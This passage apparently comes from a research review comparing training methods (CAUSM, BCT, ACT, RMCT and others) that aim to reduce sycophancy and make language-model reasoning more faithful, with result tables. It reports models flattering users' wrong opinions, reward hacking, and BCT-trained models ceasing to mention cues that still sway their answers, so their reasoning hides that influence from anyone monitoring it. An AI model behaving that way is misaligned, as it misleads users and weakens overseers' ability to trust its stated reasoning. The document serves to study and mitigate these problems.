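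Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 37% in faithfulness over the strongest alternatives. They measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning, and they measure the direct effect by replacing the question instead of adding an opinion. A model could therefore score well and still write biased reasoning for a user who states a view.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, block the direct path during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. One version prevents the answer from attending to the prompt when the model's weights are updated. Another leaves the computation unchanged but stops the update from strengthening the connections between the prompt and the answer. In one training task, the prompt includes a Stanford professor's guess at an arithmetic result, and the guess is right 75% of the time.

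These interventions made shortcut use more visible in the reasoning, but made models less susceptible to wrong hints only in some settings. We should expect this if training moves an influence into the text without removing it. The change still helps anyone monitoring the reasoning. Also, a guess that is right three times out of four deserves some weight.

### Weakening the attention heads that respond to opinions

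*CAUSM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's activations instead. Its causal graph splits the prompt into the user's preference and general knowledge. It also splits the model's internal representation into a part that has a stable causal relation to the right answer and a part whose relation to it is only spurious. If the graph is correct, the user's preference adds no information about the answer once the causal part is known.

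They look for the causal part by giving every attention head an adjustable weight and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then choose the weights that minimize

L(p) + γ × |L(p) − L(p′)|

where L is the model's loss on the right answer, *p* is the user's stated preference and *p′* is an altered version. A second optimization step adjusts *p′* to make the difference as large as possible, and γ controls the size of the penalty. The weights therefore favor heads that leave the right answer about equally likely whatever the user says. Despite the causal graph, this penalizes the total effect of the preference by any route. It would also penalize a model for becoming more accurate when a reliable user supplies the right answer.

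Li and colleagues use the learned weights to rank heads by how closely they relate to sycophancy. The simpler version of *CAUSM* removes the top ten heads. The full version calibrates the top 48 by measuring how each head's activation differs between *p* and *p′*, then subtracting a small multiple of that difference. This calibration is closer to a partial activation patch than to the ablation of opinion heads described earlier.

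The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on TruthfulQA. In the first two columns, the user tentatively accepts or rejects either a correct or an incorrect answer, which gives four kinds of prompt. In the last column, the question only implies the opinion.

| Method | Average | Worst kind of prompt | Implicit opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.2% | 23.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.8% | 22.7% | 29.1% |
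| Removing heads found by linear probes | 44.7% | 23.8% | 30.0% |
| Removing heads found by path patching | 45.7% | 25.4% | 30.0% |
| *CAUSM*, removing heads | 47.2% | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| *CAUSM*, calibrating heads | 48.1% | 32.5% | 32.4% |

Most of the improvement here seems to be in general accuracy. A model that ignored opinions would have almost no gap in accuracy between the average and the worst kind of prompt, but the gap fell only from 16.9 to 15.6 points. The evidence of reduced sycophancy is stronger on TriviaQA, where the gap fell from 27.5 to 21 points. When the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", accuracy on MMLU rose from 29.6% to 56.2% in Llama but fell from 58.5% to 57.0% in Qwen-7B-Chat.

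Li and colleagues don't report separate results for prompts in which the user endorses the right answer, so the method may also have reduced the influence of correct opinions. The influence of users' opinions was not confined to a few heads, since removing the lowest-ranked heads, eight at a time, still reduced it roughly half as much as removing the highest-ranked ones.

### Training for the same response with and without the cue

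Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would without the cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had the model answer ordinary questions, added a user's suggested answer to each prompt, and trained the model to reproduce its original response. Their method, BCT, needs no answer key.

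When the response includes reasoning, each BCT training example pairs a cued prompt with the reasoning and answer produced without the cue. Learning to write that reasoning reduces the cue's indirect effect, and learning to give that answer after it reduces the direct effect, so BCT targets the total effect.

The table shows how many percentage points more often GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer favored by each cue than without the cue. The control model trained on its own responses to prompts without cues. For "Are you sure?" and the order of responses, the figures instead show how often the model changed its answer.

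| Cue | Before | Control | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT nearly eliminated the effect of a bare suggestion but did little to reduce the effect of a written argument. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas other cues draw it toward a particular option. Training the model to resist endorsement of an answer did not teach it to evaluate the content of an argument.

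BCT also reduced the share of MMLU responses with biased but coherent reasoning from 27.2% to 15.1%, so some of the improvement was in the reasoning itself. Training only on direct answers reduced the effect of cues absent from training on reasoned answers by 30%, compared with 37% for the main version of BCT. Learning to resist a cue in direct answers therefore also helps when the model reasons, though we can't tell from the experiment which path is responsible.

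Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with ACT, which trains a model's activations to match those it computes without the cue. Before training, they tested the effect of patching those cue-free activations into the model directly. Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% when they patched one layer and 86% when they patched every layer across the prompt.

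ACT raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B avoided the wrong suggestion from 67.8% to 80.1%, and BCT raised it to 79.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and rose to 89.2% with BCT. With ACT it reached 86.7%, a change within the margin of error. Gemini answered with its reasoning mode off, so its results cannot show how either method changes the effect an opinion has through written reasoning.

Consistency training also relies on the model's uncued behavior being good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the same methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. The increase was largest in models without assistant training and nearly absent in models with it.

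### Correct opinions lose their influence too

The tests of BCT and ACT above used only wrong suggestions, so a model could score well by ignoring every suggestion. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four consistency methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with both correct and wrong suggestions. Before training, the models followed each kind more than half the time on questions they got wrong without a suggestion. Training reduced both rates by similar amounts, with the drop for correct suggestions between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

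This result is less surprising than it seems because the model doesn't know the answers to these questions and can't tell a correct "I believe the answer is B" from a wrong one. Only 239 of the 1,213 training suggestions were correct, about 20%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Ignoring users who are wrong this often is reasonable, but the model may also ignore users who are usually right. The test described earlier, which varies the user's stated reliability, would show whether it does.

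Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that treated a suggestion as correct with 80% probability. This mostly weakened the training effect without making the models more selective.

The position of the suggestion mattered more than its correctness. Training always placed the suggestion before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and a method that matches attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. Varying the position during BCT made BCT work for suggestions at the end of the prompt too, but halved its benefit in Llama when the suggestion came first.

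### Did the remaining effect move?

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the remaining influence had moved to different parts of the model by resetting a known group of cue-carrying attention heads to the values they have without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, much as it did before training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The same heads therefore still carried most of the remaining influence. But these models answered with a single letter, so there was no written reasoning for the influence to move into.

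Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested models that reason in writing. After BCT, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b mentioned the cue less often when adding it had switched their answer to the cued one. The researchers conclude that BCT can teach a model to hide that a cue still influences its answer.

Some of these switches happened by chance, because the researchers sampled each prompt only once. If training weakens a cue, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, and in those cases the cue had no influence for the model to mention. But this can't explain the whole result, because on untrained cues gpt-oss-20b switched about as often as before on average but mentioned the cues less. The cues it didn't mention could still have influenced its answers through the reasoning.

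Their alternative, RMCT, rewards a model for giving the cued answer equally often with and without the cue. Suppose the model gives that answer in 40% of runs with the cue and 5% without it. A run with the cue earns −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21 if it gives the cued answer, and +0.14 if it doesn't. The reward depends only on the answer, so the model isn't penalized for mentioning the cue. On untrained cues, RMCT reduced switching as much as BCT in Llama and more in gpt-oss-20b, without significantly reducing mentions of the cue. RMCT targets the cue's total effect without constraining the direct and indirect effects separately, so both could change, or even cancel each other out.

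The table compares what each method tries to change with what its developers measured.

| Method | What training targets | What the study measured afterward |
|---|---|---|
| FRODO (Paul and colleagues) | Stronger effect of reasoning on the answer | Accuracy and the effect of replacing the reasoning |
| *CASE* (Wang and colleagues) | Smaller direct effect, stronger effect of reasoning | Effects of replacing the question or the reasoning |
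| Blocked updates (Jia and colleagues) | Less learning through the direct path | Sensitivity of the answer to the prompt and the reasoning |
| *CAUSM* (Li and colleagues) | Smaller total effect on the right answer | Accuracy with mixed opinions |
| BCT (Chua and colleagues) | Smaller direct and indirect effects | Total effect of wrong cues |
| ACT (Irpan and colleagues) | Smaller change in activations | How often the model avoids a wrong suggestion |
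| RMCT (Imran and colleagues) | Smaller total effect | Switches toward wrong cues and mentions of them |

None of these studies reports the natural direct and indirect effects of a user's opinion on the answer, with written reasoning as the mediator, both before and after training. The transplants in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* could be used to measure these effects. An experimenter would test all four combinations of prompt and reasoning for both the original and the trained model, using correct and wrong opinions. Both models should answer the same questions, including those where the opinion no longer changes the trained model's answer, because excluding them would leave out the cases in which training worked.

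Placing the original model's reasoning in the trained model would then show whether training had changed how the model writes its reasoning or how it uses that reasoning. The better target may also depend on the task. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, restoring unpressured reasoning worked much better on visual mathematics than on pathology images. Protecting the reasoning could therefore help a great deal with visual mathematics, while pathology images would also need a method that reduces the direct effect.
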